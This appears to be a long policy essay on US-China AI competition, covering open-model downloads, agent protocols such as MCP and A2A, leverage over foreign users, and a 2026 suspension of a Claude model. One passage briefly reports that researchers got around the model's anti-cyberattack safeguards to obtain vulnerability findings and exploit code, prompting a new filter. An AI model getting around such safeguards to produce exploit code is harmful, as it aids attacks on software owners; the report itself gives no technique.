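China doesn't gain control over the people who download its models. Alibaba can't switch off a downloaded copy of Qwen, just as Meta can't switch off Sahabat-AI, and the copy sends no data to Alibaba unless someone adds software to do so. A maker that raises its prices can also lose customers to other hosts of the same model. DeepSeek faced this risk in August, when it raised its list price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla's figures.

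Open models have also not stayed popular for long. Lambert and Brand describe three periods since ChatGPT appeared, in which first European, then American and then Chinese models accounted for more than half of downloads and derivatives. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. Shares of derivatives change more slowly, and Meta's Llama still had about 10 percent of new ones in early 2026 despite few recent releases. A developer who has built a product on Qwen apparently has only a weak reason to stay with it.

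The most lasting effect may be on American companies. A customer satisfied with a free Chinese model won't pay OpenAI or Anthropic for the same work, so the American companies lose the sale even if Alibaba earns nothing.

Chinese laboratories do not release the weights of every model. Alibaba withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its flagship model of September 2025, and sold access to it. Moonshot's license for K3 is a milder restriction. A laboratory that trails the leaders can attract attention with free models, but once its best model is good enough to sell, releasing the weights means giving up more income. If more Chinese laboratories withhold their best models for this reason, foreign users will keep the models they already have but may have to pay for later ones.

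### American open models

Nathan Lambert, who compiled the download figures with Florian Brand, also campaigns for more investment in open models and AI research in the United States. He launched his campaign, the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), in August 2025. He had first called it the "American DeepSeek Project", as he recounted in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*. The same month OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

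Nvidia followed with new versions of its Nemotron models, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, released Inkling, which has 952 billion parameters. By the summer of 2026, Nvidia and its rival AMD had each published over 200 new models on Hugging Face since January, more than any other company. Many are versions of existing models that the two companies tuned for their own chips, so they partly advertise the hardware. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in those months were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, so a count of American releases exaggerates how much of the work is American.

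The policy case for American open models is a version of the adoption-first view. According to Jin and colleagues, Nvidia and other technology companies argue that leadership depends on widely used open models as well as on frontier models and hardware, because open models attract developers who strengthen the surrounding ecosystem. Jensen Huang's open letter of July 2026 was part of their campaign. The Department of Energy has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which treats open weights as infrastructure for science.

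In CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, which RAND published in March 2026, Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen recommend that Washington give more support to American open models, recalibrate its export controls, and create incentives for companies to use permissive licenses. The recommendation on licenses fits the evidence well, because developers value the freedom to adapt a model and keep it.

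American export controls may have pushed Chinese developers toward open models, which they can run without American permission. Jin and colleagues found that around major American policy events, such as new chip controls, developers more often copied AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week for projects linked to China and 0.012 for those linked to the United States. But the study shows only that the increase coincided with the policy events, and Beijing was encouraging open-source software years before the controls.

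The main argument against releasing more American open models is that Chinese laboratories can download them too. The safeguards that slowed Moonshot's distillation in November work only on hosted models, not on published weights. This is a good reason to keep the most capable models closed, but a much weaker reason to withhold a small model that runs on a phone.

### Has the trend changed?

Individual American models have done very well. Lambert and Brand compare models of similar size with what they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

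score = a model's downloads after *t* days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

A score of 1 therefore means a model is level with the tenth most popular model of its size. The larger GPT-OSS model scored about 20 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 despite receiving plenty of attention. Some Chinese models also did well, including Z.ai's GLM-5, which scored 20 after 30 days.

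Lambert and Brand's lists of the most-downloaded models in each size class, from May 2026, are surprisingly favorable to the United States:

| Parameters | Most-downloaded model | Maker | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | Alibaba | 207 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 152 million |
| 10–50 billion | GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 68 million |
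| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 22 million |
| 100–250 billion | GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 38 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 25 million |

American models led four of the seven classes. The two Llama models date from 2024 and have had more time to be downloaded, but GPT-OSS was less than ten months old. In the larger of its two classes, it had more than eight times as many downloads as the most popular Qwen model.

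These successes haven't changed the overall trend. Lambert and Brand counted about 56 million downloads by March 2026 for the newer American entrants, led by Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM. Qwen had 154 million in February alone. Despite its many downloads, GPT-OSS appeared in only 0.7 percent of the single-family papers that Dunivin examined in 2026.

The rate of new derivatives, the best available check, suggests that American models did not draw developers away from Qwen in large numbers in the second half of 2026. If they had, Qwen's growth should have slowed noticeably. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. At that pace, the summer total of 151,448 would have grown to between 173,000 and 177,000 by the end of November, which is close to Hugging Face's figure of "more than 170,000".

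The newest American models came out too late to affect these totals. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-2-Mini received 6,921 likes on Hugging Face in 13 days, a record for a Western model, though Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had passed 13,000 in its first month. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.4 million downloads by the end of November, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, which has a permissive license, had 1.25 million.

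American companies would gain the most from better small models, which account for most downloads. Qwen leads both size classes below 5 billion parameters, and even the smaller GPT-OSS model is too large for most phones. Google's Gemma is the American family best placed to compete in small models. Sunflower's developer chose Gemma for the same reasons that have made Qwen popular.

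## Whether technical standards for AI give a country leverage

Developers can switch easily between American and Chinese models, partly because rival companies accept requests in the same format. This shared format is a technical standard, an agreed way of doing something that lets products from different makers work together. A country's companies can write a standard that the whole world uses and gain very little from it, although the AI Action Plan counted setting global standards among the rewards of wide adoption.

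Committees write formal standards. ISO and IEC, two international bodies that set standards for industry, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, sets standards for communications networks. A company's own format can also become a de facto standard if it becomes popular, as *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) explains. Companies can usually ignore either kind. *Position* (2026) argues that they adopt technical standards because a common format is cheaper than a separate arrangement with every partner, and that such standards are politically easy because governments give up no legal authority.

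### Three interfaces that rival companies share

A developer's program reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies. OpenAI's rivals commonly copy the one it designed, Chat Completions. The program sends the conversation so far to a web address, along with a model name and a key that identifies the account to bill. The server returns the model's answer in a set layout so the program can find it.

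A developer can move from OpenAI to DeepSeek by changing the address, the key and the model name, according to DeepSeek's *Your First API Call*. Anthropic lists the same three changes for people who want to use Claude through OpenAI's software. OpenAI decides what its own servers accept, no committee governs the interface, and rivals copy as much of it as they like.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects models to tools such as databases and calendars. The owner of a tool runs a small program called an MCP server. When an AI application connects, the server sends it a list of the tool's actions and the information each one needs. The model picks an action and fills in the details, and the application sends the request to the server, which returns the result.

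A common protocol could cut the software needed to connect 10 AI applications to 100 tools from 1,000 separate pieces to 110, because each application and each tool would need only one. SD Times reported that by December 2025 developers had built more than 10,000 servers for one such protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it.

That month Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which belongs to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named eight top-tier members, all American companies. Each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects, according to The Stack. Chinese companies joined one tier down. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Huawei and Lenovo in February, and Alibaba followed in August,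 according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Few companies would pay to join if they planned to ignore MCP, though membership doesn't prove that a company has built products on it.

Google launched the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 so that AI agents from different companies could hand work to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card, send a task and get the result back without a person arranging the exchange. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, to the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect to phone assistants in this way, so a user can ask the assistant to start a video call.

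In March 2026, seven American companies and Germany's SAP held the eight seats on the steering committee of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, according to its governance page. Huawei had no seat, though it was building the protocol into its phones. In August, A2A moved to the same foundation as the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

### What the maker of a standard can gain

Mobile phones show how a technical standard can earn a country money. The European standards institute ETSI helped to establish GSM, the standard for second-generation phones, and to form 3GPP, the partnership behind later generations. These standards include patented inventions that phone makers need a license to use. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains that a company whose patented technology becomes the global standard gets royalties and a head start on competitors, and that a country with a larger share of the patents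 gains more. As a hypothetical example, if phone makers sold a billion phones a year and paid $5 in royalties on each, a country whose companies owned 30 percent of the patents by value would earn $1.5 billion a year.

The companies that created the AI interfaces collect no licensing fees on them. The Model Context Protocol's governance rules put its code and specification under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use them for free and covers contributors' patents on their contributions. OpenAI earns nothing when a developer sends DeepSeek a request in OpenAI's format. A company that never contributed to MCP could still claim a patent on some part of how agents work, but any fees would go to that company, not to the people who wrote the protocol.

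Control over changes to a standard may give more leverage. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two lead maintainers, who can veto any decision and appoint the core maintainers. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, one lead maintainer, Den Delimarsky, worked at Anthropic when he took the role in April 2026, and a new core maintainer worked at Amazon. The rules give these positions to individuals and reserve none for companies, but people know most about what their own employer's products need.

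If the maintainers made a change that shut out Huawei's software, Huawei could keep the old version or publish its own, because nobody can revoke the license. Huawei would lose its easy connection to tools that had moved to the new version, and the owners of those tools would lose Huawei's users. A company that made such a change would also give every other foreign user a reason to prepare an alternative.

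OpenAI has even less control over the companies that copy its interface. It has released a newer interface, Responses, but TanStack's *OpenAI-Compatible Adapter*, a guide for web developers, says that few compatible providers offer it. Virtually all of them offer the older Chat Completions.

People who write a standard also learn about changes to it early. OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on MCP's first official extension, which lets tools show interactive screens inside an AI application, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Both companies could presumably prepare their products before the extension was released in January 2026. But changes to MCP begin as written proposals, and maintainers must record their decisions and reasons, so an engineer in Shenzhen who follows the project can see most changes coming. Some companies may get a head start of a few weeks or months, which is useful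 commercially but gives a government almost nothing to bargain with.

Default settings can steer customers more reliably than technical standards can. Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but it recommends its own interface for the full set of features, including citations and extended reasoning. A developer who follows that advice writes code in Anthropic's format and has a little more work to do to switch providers. On Huawei's phones, the defaults benefit a Chinese company. Google invented the protocol that Huawei's assistant, Celia, uses, but Huawei decides how Celia works and which services it suggests.

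Certification gives a government the most power, because a government can make it compulsory. In June 2026, China announced a seven-part national standard for connecting agents, which includes its own protocol. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) says that MCP and A2A didn't fully meet the industry's needs. Under the Chinese system, a registration service checks each agent, opens an account for it and issues a unique identity code. Agents must verify each other's identity before they interact, and the service can suspend or revoke an agent's registration.

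The standard is voluntary for now, but Chinese officials plan to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, warns that every agent operating in China may then need one. Beijing could use that requirement to keep an American agent out of its market. But it could do the same with an ordinary licensing law, so its leverage comes more from its authority over a large market than from having designed the protocol. To gain similar power abroad, it would have to persuade other governments to require the codes and to let Chinese organizations issue them.

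Huawei helped draft the national standard and is one of its pilot users, according to 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026). It evidently sees no need to choose between the Chinese protocol and the American one. Supporting both takes some engineering time but protects Huawei if either becomes a requirement somewhere.

### Why an open standard is hard to exploit

Companies adopted MCP and A2A because they can use them without paying or asking permission, but that freedom also lets customers leave an AI provider. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that putting the two protocols under one foundation could give businesses more flexibility to choose providers by cost or performance. That flexibility would weaken the network effect that protects the provider with the most users.

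DeepSeek copied Anthropic's interface as well as OpenAI's, and said in *Using the Anthropic API* that it was meeting demand for Anthropic's "API ecosystem". A programmer can therefore run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's API also accepts requests that name a Claude Opus model and sends them to DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to the company's *使用 Anthropic API*. Anthropic designed the tool and the format, but DeepSeek gets paid and the tokens count toward China's share of model use.

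An American company could try to prevent this by keeping its interface private. Fewer developers would then write software for it, and rivals would have a good reason to promote an open alternative. In August 2025, IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A instead of competing with it. A company may well gain more from a small advantage in a widely used standard than from full control of one that few people use.

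The internet's basic protocols were also free to use, and the United States still gained a great deal of power from the internet. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) summarizes an argument by political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who attribute American surveillance power to a near-monopoly on the flow of information online. The protocols helped the network grow, but the US government could monitor other countries' traffic because so much of it passed through American companies.

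If AI follows the same pattern, the nationality of MCP's authors will matter much less than whose clouds and models handle the requests. An open interface could still help the United States indirectly by enlarging the market while American companies hold most of it. It would also help Chinese companies wherever they are cheaper.

### China in the standards committees

China's government is closely involved in formal standards. The Standardization Administration of China represents the country in ISO and IEC, and the industry ministry represents it in the ITU, according to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute. China took part in 465 of ISO's technical committees and subcommittees in 2005, and in 668 according to a 2023 Carnegie Endowment article. In November 2026, a Chinese official said the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development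 of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 29 cover general matters such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing.

The figure of 78 comes from the regulator that organizes the work, and it doesn't show how many companies outside China follow any of these standards. Chinese companies expanding abroad have themselves found it hard to adapt to the standards there. In April 2026, officials met executives from Huawei, Alibaba and other companies in Beijing to discuss the problem, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026).

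SESEC also describes a Chinese draft standard that would let developers program different makers' chips in the same way. This could weaken the hold of Nvidia's CUDA on developers. But the draft got overwhelmingly negative feedback because it demanded more than many major chipmakers' products could do, a problem that a committee can't fix by redrafting the standard.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the United States should worry about other countries adopting China's AI rules, mostly regulations such as audits of training data, registers of approved algorithms and limits on political content. A government that buys cheap Chinese systems, runs them on Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy these rules for convenience. Chinese products would already comply, but an American company would have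 to build a special version for that country, leave the market, or suppress answers that Beijing dislikes. Wong and Fedasiuk point out that China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and is translating its technical standards for use in Southeast Asia.

One comparison is with the European Union, where Apple delayed several AI features and blamed EU regulation. Foreign rules can be expensive for American companies, but Europe is too large and rich a market for Apple to leave, while few American companies would redesign a product for Laos. The argument that standards give a country leverage would be much stronger if countries the size of Indonesia or Brazil adopted Chinese-style rules.

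Both are among the 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as an attempt to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. Joining is much easier than rewriting a country's laws, and Indonesian companies still run Sahabat-AI on American technology despite the country's membership.

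Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's diplomacy may have been "more performative than substantive", but still expect Beijing to gain in reputation. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) sees Beijing's priorities shifting from infrastructure and technical standards toward the norms and institutions that govern AI. These are easier to announce than a working protocol, and compliance with them is harder to check.

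The UN bodies have a similar weakness. In November 2026, 179 countries agreed on the ITU's priorities, including AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). They had also re-elected its American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). China clearly doesn't control the organization, but priorities that 179 governments all accept are unlikely to make any of them change course.

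Zhu, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, warned that national rivalry could fragment AI standards and reduce the role of ISO and IEC. China's standard for AI agents is an example. Chinese officials said there was no international consensus to follow, so they wrote national rules first. SESEC thinks they will very probably propose these rules to ISO, IEC and the ITU later.

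## Whether a supplier can use foreign dependence as leverage

A technical standard gives a government little leverage over the foreigners who use it, but a company that handles foreigners' requests can give it much more. The government can order the company to hand over data that passes through its servers or to stop serving certain customers. Political scientists call this *weaponized interdependence*, a term from Farrell and Newman (2019), which explains when it works.

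To use foreign dependence as leverage, a state needs legal or physical power over a hub, a point in a network that others can't easily avoid. It also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use that power. It can then watch the traffic through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut some users off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Neither works well in the world oil market, where a buyer that one country refuses can go to another seller.

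Their main example is SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the bank that later became Citibank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT, and each new member gave the others less reason to leave.

In 1992, an international body that fights money laundering asked for SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them. The subpoena was much harder to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. American investigators then used the records to trace terrorists' money.

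SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, became a chokepoint in 2012. A US Senate committee backed sanctions on it if it kept serving Iranian banks, and the European Union banned it from doing so. SWIFT disconnected the banks, including Iran's central bank. Restoring their access became a priority for Iran in the nuclear talks and part of the deal that followed. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by this kind of bargaining advantage. Other sanctions were also hurting Iran, so the advantage did not come from SWIFT alone.

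In 2018, the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened to use SWIFT again, this time against European wishes. SWIFT cut off important Iranian banks anyway, and Germany's foreign minister began to talk about separate European payment channels. Farrell and Newman expected these channels to have little practical effect in the short term. But they thought allies were a greater threat than enemies to American power over such networks, because allies are better able to build alternatives.

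### Which layers of AI could serve as chokepoints

The damage from a cut-off depends on how long the customer needs to find a replacement and how good the replacement is:

cost of a cut-off = (loss per day × days until replacement) + lasting loss from a worse replacement

Suppose a bank loses $1 million for each day without AI. If it can switch to another company's model in two days, the first part of the cost is $2 million. If it loses its cloud provider and needs 200 days to move, that part is $200 million.

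Chips are the hardest layer to replace, but a ban on selling them takes effect slowly. A data center in Jakarta can keep running on the chips it has while its owner looks for another supplier. Farrell and Newman report that an American decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, apparently led China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. The United States also shares control of the chip supply with Taiwan and the Netherlands, as it shared control of SWIFT with the European Union. Future shipments still give a supplier some leverage in negotiations, and some of the people Winter-Levy interviewed wanted to trade chips for concessions.

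Cloud services are the closest counterpart to SWIFT. The three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, compete with one another, but the US government could give all three the same order, so a foreign government can't protect itself by switching between them. The order could take effect at once, while a ministry might need a year to move its records and software. Cloud services also allow the panopticon effect, because American law can compel these companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

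A company can switch off a hosted model even faster, but customers can also replace it faster, since rivals accept requests in the same format. However, a replacement protects a customer against the US government only if the government can't cut it off too. Moving from Claude to ChatGPT would help if Anthropic had a failure, but not if an American export order covered both.

A supplier cannot shut off open weights that users have already downloaded. If Washington ordered Amazon to stop serving DeepSeek, a customer could take the same weights to a host in another country. Popular Chinese open models therefore weaken America's leverage over their users by giving them an alternative, but they don't give Beijing leverage over those users. China has better chokepoints elsewhere in the AI supply chain. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser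 (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the United States cut foreign users off from hosted models for the first time. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work.

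Researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this. David Sacks said the White House asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei declined.

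On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, including Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Older Claude models stayed available.

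The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export. This letter applied to foreigners everywhere. The department regularly sends chip companies narrower letters about specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule meant to keep American products from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't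 an export, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that the US government could monitor internet traffic but lacked the institutions to make American internet companies cut foreigners off. In June 2026 the government found a legal tool that worked within hours, though it might not survive in court.

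On June 26, the department let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government computing power for testing and expanded early access to some future models. Any bargaining advantage the order gave Washington was over an American company.

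Anthropic also reported that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests are right, the order kept very little from a foreign attacker who could use a Chinese model instead.

### How allies and customers reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", but blamed nobody for the suspension, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The European Commission said such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. British politician Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, SiliconANGLE reported. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure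 can unplug it, Fortune (2026) reported.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, also tried to get access back. At the G7 summit in Evian, he discussed with other leaders and technology executives how "trusted partners" might use the best models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Gordon's *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026) reported that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defenses. Japan would still have depended on Washington. Within two weeks, the US government had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied.

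The suspension of Fable 5 was not a bargaining move against the allies. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order covered foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Washington isn't known to have asked Paris or Ottawa for anything in return for lifting it. The suspension showed that the United States can switch off a hosted model abroad, but not whether another government would change its policy to get the model back. It also lasted less than three weeks, whereas Iran's banks had been cut off from SWIFT for three years when Iran signed the nuclear deal.

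A cut-off that also affects Americans would make a poor threat. Anthropic had to shut everyone out because the order covered foreigners living in the United States, but Washington could make a better threat by targeting a single country. Anthropic and OpenAI already withhold their models from China, so the government could probably have them do the same to another country without affecting most American users.

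### Whether customers left

Within days of the order, Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and told customers that no one should be able to take frontier intelligence away from them. Its shares rose more than 30 percent in one day, Gordon reported.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, provides the best available measure of what customers did. It tracked prompt tokens on OpenRouter. The last column below adds up its figures for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai.

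| Week, June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | Five Chinese companies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before the launch) | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 (launch and order) | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The article concludes that Z.ai took Anthropic's share, but its own figures don't support that very well. The five Chinese companies had a slightly smaller share at the end of June than in the week of the order, so Z.ai probably took most of its gains from other Chinese companies. Anthropic handled over a fifth more tokens in the last week than in the week before Fable 5 came out, because traffic across the platform had grown by a third.

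Some of the change may also be a counting error. The table lists Z.ai at zero in the first two weeks, while the article's daily data show it between 1 and 2 percent. Low prices also gave customers a reason to try Chinese models, regardless of what Washington did.

OpenRouter's users can switch models more easily than almost any other customers, so a rush away from American models should have shown up there first, but it didn't in June. By August, Anthropic's share of tokens was down to about 12 percent, but it still collected roughly half of all spending on the platform, according to Fortune (2026). Customers seem to be sending cheap, routine work elsewhere rather than abandoning a supplier they no longer trust.

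The suspension was a mild test, however. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few businesses had built anything on it, as the research firm Forrester pointed out. Users could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Losing every American model at once, after years of building on them, would harm customers far more and give them a much stronger reason to leave American suppliers.

### Building an independent supply

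Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the American order that depending on American AI is a risk. They cite two models as responses to the order: one that Rio de Janeiro's city government published that month, built on Alibaba's Qwen, and one from the Japanese company Sakana, which promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. But developing and releasing a model takes more than a few days, so the order better explains how these models were marketed than why they were built.

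Neither model offers complete independence. Rio can keep its copy of Qwen, but it relies on Alibaba to publish a better one. Sakana's product is a small model that coordinates others, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, so its independence depends on the models it calls on.

The French company Mistral is Europe's best hope for a frontier laboratory. In June it was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, about half a percent of what the four biggest American spenders planned to spend in 2026. Talks that large had probably begun before the order. The Decoder reported that some European experts wanted a large joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Europe also lacks large data centers and the power plants to supply them.

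Open-weight models are a cheaper way to avoid depending on a foreign supplier, but the steady pace of new Qwen derivatives suggests that developers didn't rush to them after June. That pace is a poor guide to what governments will do, because they move more slowly. A ministry that decided in June to stop buying American models might not sign its next contract until 2027.

Both readings of the suspension are partly right. Macron's search for a way to regain access is evidence of American power, especially since France has its own AI laboratory. Carney's call to diversify is evidence that using this power gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. SWIFT's experience suggests that customers complain long before they leave, but SWIFT's members depend on one another's membership, while users of an AI model mostly don't. If Washington repeatedly cut off access to hosted models, it would probably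 lose those customers faster than it would lose banks.

Foreign customers lose more by leaving American models when those models have a longer lead. A customer who switched to Kimi K3 when it came out would have fallen about five months behind the frontier. If the lead were two years, customers would have no comparable replacement, and a threat to withdraw the American model would be much more serious. Market share creates dependence, but it gives a government little leverage unless its companies' models are also well ahead.

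The letter of June 26 may be the most useful precedent for a government that wants such leverage. By exempting "trusted partners", Washington created a list that foreign governments want to join. The first organizations to get Mythos 5 back were American. If Washington later adds allies one at a time, it could ask each for something in return, such as stricter data center security or a ban on Huawei equipment.

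## Whether foreign revenue pays for the frontier

Foreign customers give a government little leverage while its companies are only months ahead, but their money might help those companies pull further ahead. If sales abroad pay for the next generation of models and chips, a country that cares only about the frontier should still want market share. Ron Wright, co-founder of an American coalition of AI businesses, argued in the Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that companies finance research and manufacturing from global sales, so shutting them out of large markets "shrinks the capital base that sustains U.S. innovation".

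Only part of a foreign customer's payment can go toward a better model. Some of it covers the cost of serving that customer, and the company may hand some of the rest to its shareholders:

money for the frontier = foreign revenue × share left after serving customers × share reinvested

In a hypothetical example, a company earns $10 billion abroad, keeps half after paying to run its servers, and puts 60 percent of that half into research and computing power. It then has $3 billion for frontier development, provided it can buy the chips.

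### What the companies earn

OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the three months to September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic published its figures for the same months in an amended prospectus before it listed its shares, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Nvidia reported results for the three months to October 25.

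| Latest quarter, 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Loss of about $10.9 billion |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | Profit of $77.5 billion |

GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports the OpenAI loss, which means the company spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. Anthropic blamed its own loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The two companies' revenues aren't fully comparable. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* notes that Anthropic seems to count the full value of some sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some.

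About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That was roughly $1.5 billion. If the proportion held, foreign customers paid Anthropic about $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The OpenAI figures published in the press don't break down revenue by country.

Google's AI revenue is harder to isolate because the company sells its Gemini models along with search, office software and cloud services. Its 16 percent market share, according to Synergy, implies about $27 billion of cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter, only some of it from AI. Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies together earned a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If that ratio still held in the third quarter, the six took in about $2.7 billion.

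### Half a billion users or sixty companies

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American company wins 500 million users abroad and 2 percent of them pay $5 a month:

500 million × 0.02 × $5 × 12 months = $600 million a year

The four biggest American spenders planned $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, so this $600 million of income would cover less than 0.1 percent of it. The company also has to pay to serve the 490 million people who use its product for free. At 10 cents each a month, that would take $588 million a year out of the $600 million.

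Sixty businesses each paying $10 million a year would bring in as much. Anthropic had about 250 customers paying more than that in September 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, adds that 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months came from some 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26 percent. OpenAI earned less than Anthropic that quarter, even though ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August.

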